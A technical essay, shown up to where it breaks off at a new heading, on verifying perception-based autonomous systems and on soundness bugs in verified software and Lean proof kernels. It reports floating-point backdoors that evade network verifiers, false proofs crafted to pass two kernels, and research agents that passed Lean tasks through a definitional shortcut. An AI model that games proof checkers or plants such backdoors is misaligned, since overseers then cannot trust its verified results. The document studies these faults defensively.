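The car's safety proof uses the distance reading only when the monitor decides whether to allow acceleration. Braking keeps the car safe whatever the reading is. At 20 m/s, the proof therefore requires only that the reading stays below 51 m whenever the true gap is below 47 m. A sensor that reads 230 m at a true gap of 200 m meets this condition, and so does one that reads 45 m at 25 m. This condition is easier to support than the stronger assumption that errors never exceed 4 m.

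Researchers at NASA, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing automated this kind of derivation in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). Their example is an experimental system that keeps a plane near the centreline of an airport taxiway. Its 24-layer neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading from a camera image. The plane must stay within 8 m of the centreline and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. The simplest model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right). The controller can turn left, turn right or go straight.

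1. Check that the controller keeps the plane safe when every estimate is correct.
2. Remove the camera and TaxiNet from the model, and let the estimates take any values.
3. Find the sequences of true states and estimates that end with the plane off the taxiway or turned too far.
4. Forbid the estimates that lead to those endings.

The remaining assumption about the perception component is the weakest one that guarantees the modelled plane stays safe, so any component that violates it can lead to a failure.

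Suppose the plane is on the right side of the taxiway and heading right, so only a left turn keeps it safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates: the correct one, "right side, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". The assumption allows all three. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and built a probabilistic model from them. In the published version of the model, TaxiNet identifies this state correctly 31% of the time but gives one of these three estimates 74% of the time. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore count many harmless mistakes as failures, although a 26% chance of a dangerous mistake is still far too high.

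The method also works for finer measurements. With 101 positions instead of three, TaxiNet has 303 possible outputs. Computing an assumption about the sequence of estimates took 82 seconds. The assumption had 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model of the plane and its controller. But Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet and the camera satisfy the assumption.

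Perception contracts express the same idea for continuous measurements. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define one as a map M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of permitted readings. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance.** In every state x and all the surroundings that the contract covers, the actual reading lies in M(x).
- **Correctness.** The system is safe if its readings are any values that M permits.

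For the car with the 51 m threshold, M(d) could contain all readings from d − 4 to d + 4. A sensor conforms to a wider M more easily, but if M is too wide, the system is no longer safe for every reading M allows. Ordinary verification tools can check correctness because it depends only on the controller, the physics and M. Conformance, which also depends on the network, the camera and the weather, is the part that needs support.

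### Proving bounds on the network

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so one proof can cover its outputs for infinitely many inputs. One quick method uses a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that changing the input by a distance ε changes the output by at most Lε. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences.

Suppose a photograph taken 46 m from an obstacle gives a reading of 48 m, and Lε is 2 m. Every image within ε of that photograph then gives a reading of at most 50 m. For a network that sorts images into classes, L instead bounds how fast the difference between two scores can change as the image changes. If the winning class's score exceeds every other score by more than Lε, every image within ε gets the same class.

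This covers much less of the real world than it may seem to. For MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, a typical ε is 0.3. Each image has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by c moves the image a distance of 28c, so a change of just over 1% of the brightness range reaches that limit. Dusk or a wet lens changes a photograph by far more. The proof also covers only images close to the stored ones, and it shows only that the class stays the same, not that it is correct.

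Engineers need a mathematical model of the sensor to prove something about all the inputs a system can receive. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, had such a model for a simulated racing car. The car uses LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest wall along many laser rays, so simple geometry gives the readings for any position on the track. They divided tracks into five kinds of segment, such as a straight or a sharp left turn, and trained a controller for each kind. A separate neural network predicts from the readings which controller to use.

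They then proved that the car gets safely from an entry region to an exit region in every kind of segment, and that each exit region leads into the entry region of whatever segment comes next. These results cover tracks of any length with the segments in any order. The proof doesn't assume the predictions are right. For example, at the start of a sharp turn, the corner may be out of the sensor's range, so the readings look like those on a straight. The proof covers what happens when the car then uses the wrong controller.

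Camera images depend on shadows, road surfaces, dirt and everything else in view, and no comparable formula describes them. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) add in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that neural network verification generally works only for networks of modest size.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most of these proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round the results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and also in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer does the subtraction first. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that such errors can invalidate the guarantees of network verifiers.

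Someone who controls the network can exploit this. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes adding small sums like this one to an MNIST network and using the results to switch on hidden misbehaviour. One modified network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's accuracy on a graphics processor fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when it processed images one at a time instead of ten at a time, because that changed the order of the additions.

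Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups, on 100 images each. Every set-up missed both the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on the order of additions. None of the eight computing environments they tried triggered that last backdoor, but the researchers argue that a verifier should still catch it, since nobody can easily list all the orders that real hardware may use. Calculating the proof more exactly doesn't help, because the proof would still be about the wrong function. They expect a practical solution to require strong assumptions about deployment, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier also follows.

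Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. He looked for false certificates from a formally verified program that uses the Lipschitz test. A certificate is false if the program certifies an image as robust but the network, as it actually runs, gives a different class to an image within ε. Murray found false certificates for all three networks he tried, but only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual distances, he found none for ordinary test images.

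He then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000. Murray's search proved 24 of those certificates false. Similar changes to networks for clothing images (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) gave 204 and 370 false certificates. All three counts are minimums because the search can miss false certificates.

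Murray's repair adds a bound on the rounding error to the lead the winning score must have. It rejected every certificate he had shown to be false. The table shows the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified with rounding ignored, with Murray's bound, and with a tighter bound that uses measurements from a 64-bit run.

| Images | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Tighter bound |
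|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The method certified nothing with 16-bit arithmetic, which many systems use for speed. It also assumes standard rounding, which specialised hardware may not follow. Rounding is probably a much smaller danger than bad weather for a network that a company trains itself, but a certificate that ignores rounding gives no protection against a deliberate backdoor in a network downloaded from a stranger.

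### Bounds estimated from data

Test data can cover changes in light and weather that a proof about small pixel changes can't. Li, Yang and colleagues used such data to build a perception contract for a simulated plane that lands by camera. Their simulation varied the brightness and the angle of the sun. The plane begins its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes.

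The DaRePC algorithm samples readings under all the lighting conditions and fits a centre and a radius to them, so that M(x) contains a chosen share of the readings. It then computes everywhere the plane could go if its readings could take any value in M(x). If the plane might leave the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, drops the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and tries again. If the plane is certain to leave the boxes when it starts from one of these groups, the algorithm reports a counterexample.

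The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the difference between a measured share and the true one. To be 99.9% confident that the true share is no more than 1 percentage point below the measured share, the algorithm needs

n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500.

Li, Yang and colleagues used 40,000 samples and aimed for a true share of 90% of readings conforming to the contract. After 12 rounds, 92.4% of the readings conformed. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are seen, but the algorithm fits the contract to the samples, so a fresh set of test readings would give a more reliable figure.

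Whether a lighting condition was accepted depended on the angle of the sun as well as the brightness. At nearly normal brightness, the system failed at some sun angles because glare hid the runway markings, but in dimmer light, sun at the same angles helped. All 30 simulated landings in the accepted conditions stayed inside the boxes, while 8 of 10 in the rejected conditions left them. In a second test, with a simulated racing drone, all 20 flights in the accepted conditions were safe, and 19 of 20 outside them were unsafe.

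The safety proof requires every reading to conform, but the data support a conformance rate of only 90%. In the 30 landings, 98.6% of the readings conformed, so about 14 per landing did not. The plane probably survived these because later readings corrected its course, which the proof doesn't cover. In one landing, the plane left the region that the algorithm had computed but stayed within the boxes.

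#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets an error margin from past errors without assuming that they follow any particular distribution. Suppose engineers drive the car past obstacles at known distances and record how much the sensor overstates each distance. They sort 999 errors from smallest to largest, and the 990th is 4 m. If the next reading comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 99% chance of falling in the first 990 places, so a 4 m margin is enough with a probability of at least 99%.

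The argument requires the old and new readings to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It also applies to only one reading at a time. The car makes two decisions a second, so at this rate the sensor's error could exceed the margin about once every 50 seconds. This matters only when the gap is close to the threshold.

#### Conformal shielding

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) combined this method with a shield. They simulated the taxiing task with a small wheeled robot and divided its situation into 15 states, one for each combination of five positions and three headings.

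1. Pretend that perception is perfect. For each state and each of the three actions, calculate the lowest achievable probability of failing soon after the action. Permit the action in that state if this probability is at most λ.
2. Use calibration images to turn the network's single estimate into a set of states that contains the true one with a probability of at least 1 − α.
3. While the robot moves, allow an action only if step 1 permits it in every state in the set.

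In step 2, the network gives each state a probability. If the true state gets at least 8% in about 95% of the calibration images, for example, the set for a new image contains every state with at least 8%. Suppose that set is "centre, heading straight" and "right side, heading straight". If the first state permits all three actions and the second forbids a right turn, the robot may go straight or turn left. If the set also contains a state that permits only a right turn, the robot has no permitted action.

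Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 images and used 60% for training and 15% for calibration. They tried values of 95%, 99% and 99.5% for 1 − α, and of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for λ, and computed what would happen over runs of up to 30 steps. The robot generally failed less often than with a shield that trusted the network's single estimate. But when 1 − α was 99% or higher, the sets became so large that the robot often got stuck, and it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield. At 95%, it got stuck less often and completed more runs.

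The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. Scarbro and colleagues proved that, if a robot has perfect perception and never gets stuck, its probability of failing within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is 96%, which rules out very little. They have no such bound over a whole run for imperfect perception. They wanted to prove that each permitted action is probably safe if perception is perfect afterwards, but even this requires calibration images from the states that the shielded robot visits. They collected their images by placing the robot at random on the taxiway. The shield changes where the robot goes, so the mix of images changes too, even if the light stays the same.

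They propose repeating a cycle of building the shield, running the robot with it, collecting new images and recalibrating. They haven't tested whether this cycle converges or whether it gives the guarantee they want.

### When conditions change

Neither kind of statistical bound is justified under distribution shift, when conditions in actual use differ from those in the data. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts are meaningful only if readings during operation follow the sampled distribution, and they call for ways to detect and adapt to shifts.

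A margin can also fail in conditions that the data did include. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 test readings came from dry days and were all accurate to within 4 m, while 20 came from rain and 10 of those were off by more than 4 m. A 4 m margin covers 99% of all the readings but only half of those taken in rain, so on a rainy day the risk that a reading falls outside the margin is probably closer to 50% than 1%.

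Watson and colleagues found this pattern in TaxiNet, which estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. They built a separate error model for each lighting condition and calculated the probability that the plane strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps. The calculated probabilities are worst cases, assuming the plane has at least a 0.9 probability of starting in the centre and heading straight.

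| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One model for all images | 0.307 |

The single model overestimates the system's danger tenfold in bright light and underestimates it by almost half in the dark. With separate figures for the two conditions, an airport could allow the system only in bright light. The same analysis of a simulated racing car gave a failure probability of 0.069 for four right turns and 0.338 for four left turns, so a designer might allow the car only on clockwise tracks.

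Watson and colleagues also give a rule for light that changes unpredictably. Suppose some condition on the plane's likely positions holds at the start, and every period of bright or dark light preserves it and has a failure risk of at most ε. Then the failure risk over k periods, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This replaces the assumption that the light won't change with the assumption that it will always be one of the listed kinds, here bright or dark, so the rule gives no bound for unlisted conditions such as snow.

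*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps such a list up to date with field data. It divides operating conditions into situations, such as "rain, low wind, night", and gives each its own guarantee. The component can run in shadow mode, where the system records its outputs without acting on them. Each success or failure updates the guarantee for the situation in which it occurred. If it is unclear which situation that was, the method divides the evidence among the possible ones.

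CUBICS distinguishes a lack of data from a record of failures. After 18 successes and 2 failures, with a standard weight of 2 for prior ignorance, the belief that the component works is 18/22, the belief that it fails is 2/22, and the remaining 2/22 is uncertainty. A situation with no data has an uncertainty of 1. Engineers can see from this where they need more tests, which a single failure rate would not show. However, the number of situations doubles with each two-valued condition, so three conditions make 8 situations and ten make 1,024, most of which will have little data. The method also assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays roughly constant, so a new kind of camera or an unlisted hazard such as smoke can make the old figures wrong.

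### Monitoring the assumption at run time

A monitor can sometimes catch a bad reading by comparing it with the previous one. At a steady 20 m/s, the car gets 10 m closer to the obstacle in half a second. If both readings are within 4 m of the truth, as assumed, the second must be between 2 m and 18 m lower than the first. A reading of 59 m after one of 60 m therefore means that at least one of them is off by more than 4 m. But passing this test doesn't confirm the assumption, because a sensor that always overstates the gap by 6 m would pass every time.

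Păsăreanu and colleagues turned their derived assumption into a monitor for TaxiNet. A monitor on a real plane has no access to the true position, so they derived a stricter version that uses only TaxiNet's estimates. In their model, the plane starts in the centre and responds to each command in exactly one way. If an estimate makes the plane turn right, it ends up on the right side, heading right, and the monitor then accepts only estimates that produce a left turn. The monitor in effect infers the position from the commands. The model doesn't include wind, so a gust could make the inferred position wrong.

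With this monitor, the modelled plane never broke either safety rule. The probability that the monitor stops the plane rises towards 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate version of TaxiNet. Stopping is acceptable for a plane on a taxiway if someone can take over, but a plane about to touch down would need a different fallback.

The system can act on the worst state that fits the reading instead of stopping. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) do this in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* by using a perception contract in reverse. They find all the true states in which the contract permits a reading y and pass the riskiest to the controller. If the sensor in the braking car reads 50 m and errors are at most 4 m, the true gap is between 46 m and 54 m. The controller uses 46 m and brakes, as it would with the 51 m threshold. The advantage over a fixed threshold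 is that the range of possible states can grow when readings become less reliable.

Miao and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. One network, YOLO, detected the other car, and another, LaneNet, detected the lane. They trained a further network to produce the set of possible states for each reading, using about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states from 3 hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. They then combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers to make 54 scenarios.

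With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely. With the two detection networks alone, it was safe only in the 9 scenarios with clear weather, and it crashed or left its lane in the 45 with rain and fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and kept the 9 clear-weather scenarios safe. In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so it wasn't avoiding accidents by driving very slowly.

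Miao and colleagues proved that the correction always works if the true state is always in the set. On test data, the true state was in the set 91.2% of the time. They attribute all 12 remaining failures to moments when the state was outside the set, and note that any method that learns the set from data will have this problem.

The failures were unevenly spread across the controllers, however. In the 15 bad-weather scenarios for each controller, the correction saved the car 6 times with one controller, 12 times with another and all 15 times with the third. The weather, tracks and detection networks were the same for all three. The controllers may differ in how well they tolerate a bad reading, or they may steer the car into states that were rare in the training data, as the shield did with the taxiing robot. In the second case, changing only the controller would make the perception data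 out of date.

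## Testing the checker and the code around the proof

A guarantee for a car depends on its sensors, the weather, and software that nobody has proved correct, including the interface code around a verified program and the checker itself. Engineers can test this software before anyone relies on it, which they can't do with next winter's weather.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs, and reported the results in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). IronFleet and Verdi run the same program on several servers so that the service survives if one server crashes. Chapar stores data on several servers and guarantees that anyone who can see a reply can also see the message it answers.

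They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, which are the rules the servers follow to keep their copies in agreement. The proofs covered these protocols, which programmers often get wrong. The table shows where the bugs were and how many of them the team's own testing toolkit can detect.

| Place | Bugs | Detected by the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code | 11 | 10 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 2 |
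| Specification | 2 | 1 |

Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no interface bugs at all.

One of Verdi's bugs let a client slip in an extra command. The interface code used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but didn't check whether the client's own text contained those characters. Suppose a client requests the value of key1, and the name it sends also contains a line break and a request for key2. The server handles this as two requests and sends two replies, but the client reads only one. The client's next request gets the leftover reply, and each later request gets the reply to the previous one. In the team's test, a request for key1 returned the value of key2, and a request for key2 then returned the value of key1.

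The protocol worked correctly, since the servers agreed on which commands to run and in what order. The proof assumed that each command arrived as a client had issued it, but the interface code broke that assumption. Starting each message with its length would fix the problem.

The second example comes from IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, which ran Dafny on each file and read its output. If the solver behind Dafny crashed, Dafny still printed its usual summary, which counted only the errors the solver had found, and then a separate message about the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so after a crash it reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted "false", and went on to build it. Such crashes happened in practice because the IronFleet download combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries. The build took about as long as usual and showed no warning. To fix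 the bug, the developers only had to make NuBuild look for the crash message first.

A third bug shows that verified code can also fail. When a Verdi server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, another server had to list them, using a function that came from verified code. The function called itself once for each entry, so it ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it needs. Fonseca and colleagues count this as an interface bug because the false assumption was about the machine.

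One of the specification bugs is open to dispute. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet ignores the second copy. The team switched this feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification, even though a counter that should have gone up by 1 could now go up by 2. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant their specification to require duplicates to be ignored, and they added a comment to the code to make that clear.

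Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after a long search is good evidence that the proofs worked. A verified part can break its specification only if the program contains an error and the verification contains a matching one that hides it, whereas a single error in interface code is enough to cause a bug. But the study covered only three prototypes and concentrated on their source code and specifications, so it may understate problems in the operating system, the compiler or the core of the verifier.

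### Testing what the proof assumes

The toolkit leaves out the verified code and tests the assumptions around it. For Verdi, the team wrote three small programs that connect directly to the interface code. They check that messages arrive unchanged, both between servers and between clients and servers, and that the log of past commands is intact after a crash. While these programs run, a fuzzer (a program that supplies random or deliberately awkward inputs) duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts disk writes and occasionally returns errors from the operating system.

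Other tests check the tools by giving the verifier programs that it ought to reject, on the same machine and with the same settings as the real build. Before each release, a team that uses Dafny for the sum from 0 to n could submit the version with the two lines of the loop swapped, and stop the release if Dafny accepts it. This takes seconds and would have exposed the NuBuild bug, but it wouldn't catch every such fault. In another bug, Dafny reported files as verified if the user interrupted it halfway, and the toolkit missed that. Fonseca and colleagues therefore also recommend that verification tools treat any unexpected ending as a failure.

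The toolkit's score of 13 out of 16 overstates its effectiveness, because the team designed the toolkit after finding the bugs. The score doesn't show what share of new bugs such a toolkit would find.

A 2011 study found a similar pattern in compilers. Yang and colleagues tested 11 C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Fonseca and colleagues report that the tests found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* reports that the CompCert bugs were in its unverified front end and that the verified optimisation passes had none.

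That report, from April 2026, describes a much larger test. Its author removed lean-zip's theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't assume the code was perfect and give up early, and then had Claude attack the program. Sixteen fuzzers ran lean-zip 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. Claude also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on the C library zlib.

The test found no memory errors in the verified code, but the unverified code that opens ZIP archives crashed. It read the expected data size from the file and requested that much memory without checking the size against the file's actual length. A 156-byte file could list a size of billions of gigabytes, which made the program run out of memory. The ordinary unzip program makes this check and doesn't crash.

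The other fault was in Lean's runtime, on which every Lean program depends. When a program allocates an array, the runtime adds a few bytes to the requested size for its own records. For sizes close to the largest number the computer can store, the sum wrapped round to a small number, so the runtime reserved too little memory and could write past the end of it. An archive with a false size could trigger this fault too, because of the same missing comparison in the interface code.

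The clean result for the verified code is a limited test of the proofs, because the tools in this experiment detect crashes and memory errors, whereas lean-zip's main theorem is about recovering the original data after compression. Lean's type system also prevents many memory errors in programs that have no theorems, and Claude attributed much of the clean result to it.

### When the kernel accepts a false proof

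If a kernel accepts one contradiction, a proposer can use it to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Mathematicians now depend on kernels for proofs that nobody can read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the next day, the organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

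Kernel bugs long seemed a minor worry. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) says that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. It adds that ordinary test suites are poor at finding such bugs because the bugs are rare and occur mostly in situations the developer never thought of. AI models have proved good at finding those situations. Claude helped to find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq (formerly Coq), the proof assistant behind Verdi and Chapar. Lean had so many in 2026 that the mathematician Terence Tao spoke of a "summer of Lean soundness bugs", a phrase that *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) quotes in an attack on the whole approach.

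#### The Collatz "disproof"

The best-known case involved the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. Both Lean's kernel and the independent kernel nanoda accepted it.

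*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, contains long extracts from the explanation by Lean's creator, de Moura. When Lean's kernel processed a certain kind of definition, it dropped one part without checking it. The nanoda kernel did check that part, but a different bug made it accept what Kumar's file had put there. nanoda's developer had already fixed that bug, but the version in use was a week old. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

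According to the postmortem, the two kernels failed because of unrelated bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file. This contradicts *The Industrialization of Noise*, which attributes the failures to "shared architectural blind spots". But lean4lean, the kernel that Carneiro has partly verified, did share the official kernel's bug, because its code for such definitions is a translation of the official code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation".

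#### Three faults in September

In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more faults that OpenAI's internal models had found. Each could be triggered only by a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to someone checking a stranger's proof rather than their own.

Because of the first fault, whether the kernel treated two expressions as equal could depend on which expressions it had compared before. An OpenAI agent used this fault to construct two different proofs of a contradiction, and nanoda rejected both. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* lists four official kernel versions that accept another false proof based on the same fault. Most of the other kernels tested there reject it, but rpylean and nyaya also accept it.

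In the second, the kernel gave an answer in a doubtful case where it should have rejected the proof. Nanoda made the same mistake, although its developers wrote it separately, while lean4lean is believed not to have this bug. So *The Industrialization of Noise* is right that kernels can miss the same errors, though its example is the wrong one.

The third fault was in the memory management of Lean's runtime. A counter could overflow, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data and make it accept a contradiction. The kernel's rules were correct, but the kernel no longer ran as written. A reply in the forum discussion *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* explains that a user can also corrupt Rocq's memory, after which nothing is certain.

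#### Compiled code that disagreed with its definition

Another case from September arose from a mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled code, not from a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For positions extremely far beyond the end, the logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Because a Lean proof can use results from compiled code, the company's researchers could calculate the same value both ways and prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. They could then use that contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

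The editor displayed its ticks beside this theorem, but the list of axioms showed the trick, because it included one with `_native` in its name. Anyone who accepts such an axiom trusts both the compiler and every place where a library replaces a definition with faster code. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that earlier bugs of this kind had also produced contradictions. It also describes a front-end bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that closely resembles the NuBuild one. A search tactic could report success although no theorem had passed the kernel's normal check.

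The table lists these faults, together with one from July in which hostile code had to run in the same process as the kernel.

| Fault in Lean | What would have exposed a false proof |
|---|---|
| Missing check on part of a definition (Collatz) | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Answers that depended on earlier comparisons | nanoda |
| Doubtful case not rejected | Probably lean4lean |
| Overflowing memory counter | A kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |
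| Hostile code in the kernel's process | Checking an exported proof in a separate process |
| Compiled code that disagreed with its definition | The list of axioms |

### How one file can deceive two kernels

Suppose two kernels each wrongly accept 1 in 1,000 bad proofs, and their errors are independent. A random bad proof would then pass both with probability 1 in a million. This model is reasonable for honest mistakes, because a mathematician who makes one has no reason to make the particular kind that both kernels miss.

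A proposer that keeps whatever passes doesn't choose at random. It needs only one file that both kernels accept, and it may be able to construct that file from two separate weaknesses. Putting two false proofs into one file wouldn't work, since each kernel would reject the proof aimed at the other. The Collatz file worked because Lean's kernel never checked the dropped part, so the file's author could fill that part with anything, including whatever nanoda would wrongly accept. Lean's notice about the bug gives the same explanation. A kernel that skips a check therefore does more harm than one that makes an isolated mistake, because the skipped part can contain an attack on the next kernel.

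The proposer may also find bugs by using the public bug reports for Lean and nanoda. Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggests another explanation for the timing, which is that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs. In either case, a second kernel with a known bug gives little protection, so users have to keep every checker up to date.

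All of this can happen without a model setting out to deceive. Companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that pass, which strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a group of research agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. Checking the proofs with more kernels wouldn't have helped, because each proof was valid for the definition as it stood. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using the strictest available checks during training as well as on the final results, so that the model doesn't learn such shortcuts.

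### Choosing between the remedies

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists three ways to deal with doubts about a kernel: recheck the proof with an independent kernel, prove the kernel correct, or keep it small enough for people to check by reading.

#### Small kernels

The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has about 500 lines. It is small because it omits features that Lean's kernel includes, such as rules for complicated data types and for running recursive functions. Users of HOL Light construct these from simpler parts outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem. This would have helped in 2026, since several of Lean's bugs, including the one behind the Collatz file, were in its handling of data types. The drawback is that HOL Light has to derive many steps that Lean's kernel performs directly. A small kernel also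 doesn't guarantee soundness. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post about the Collatz affair, concedes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that another could turn up tomorrow.

Lean users can't shrink its kernel, but its developers have made the kernel check more of its own work. Since September it has verified the rules it generates for each data type, and it refuses to compute extremely large numbers unless the user raises the limit. Lean now requires a recent version of the arithmetic library GMP, because bugs in older versions could lead to unsound results. GMP was already part of the trusted base, though few users are likely to have thought of it.

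#### Verified kernels

The value of a correctness proof for the kernel depends on what the proof leaves out. lean4lean's proof doesn't yet cover nested data types, which is where the Collatz bug was. A kernel with an incomplete proof is itself a partly verified system, and its bugs are likely to be in the unverified part.

Even a complete proof covers only the kernel's code, not the runtime that executes it. The verified kernel con-leche runs on Lean's runtime, as lean4lean does, so the overflowing counter could in principle have corrupted either of them. The correctness proof must also be checked, and if Lean's own kernel checks it, a bug in Lean could let a faulty proof about con-leche through. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger such a bug by chance, so this is mainly a concern if an untrusted model wrote the proof.

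#### Several independent kernels

For most users, a second kernel takes the least effort of the three remedies, and it has the best record. One such kernel, nanoda, runs on different software from the official kernel and rejected several of the false proofs of 2026. De Moura recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations passed when members of the community ran it through checkers they had built themselves.

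The number of kernels can mislead, however. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena had 36 entries, but many were variants of the same code. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs in its tests, while a kernel in Fortran accepted 6. Some of the tests are attacks that developers already know about and have fixed, so a perfect score doesn't show whether a kernel would reject a new one.

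Adding kernels also leads to more false alarms. lean4lean accepted none of the invalid proofs but rejected 7 of the 150 valid ones, including the Navier–Stokes proof. A user who requires every kernel to accept a proof, as Comparator's strictest option does, would have to spend time investigating each such rejection. A team that gets used to overruling one of its checkers will probably also overrule it when it correctly rejects a proof. It seems better to choose two or three kernels with separate origins, at least one of which doesn't use Lean's runtime, and to take every disagreement seriously.

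#### Sandboxes and separate processes

If the kernel runs in the same process as the code in a proof file, that code can interfere with it. The July fault involved such interference, though Lean's developers point out that hostile code running there already has simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator's sandbox and export step guard against this interference. Lean's August release notes list five soundness bugs, three of which didn't affect Comparator users. The other two, including the Collatz bug, survived the export, and the notes recommend using an external kernel such as nanoda to guard against them. A sandbox and a second kernel therefore protect against different faults, and someone who checks proofs from an untrusted model needs both.

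Neither helps with the interface code of the finished program. Comparator could confirm every theorem about lean-zip without checking the code that opens archives. Fuzzing that code takes less effort, since one person and an AI agent found both faults in lean-zip over a weekend. Fuzzing can't prove that no faults remain, so it makes sense to keep the interface code short and to verify the parts that most systems share, such as code for sending and receiving messages.

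#### Looking at the proof itself

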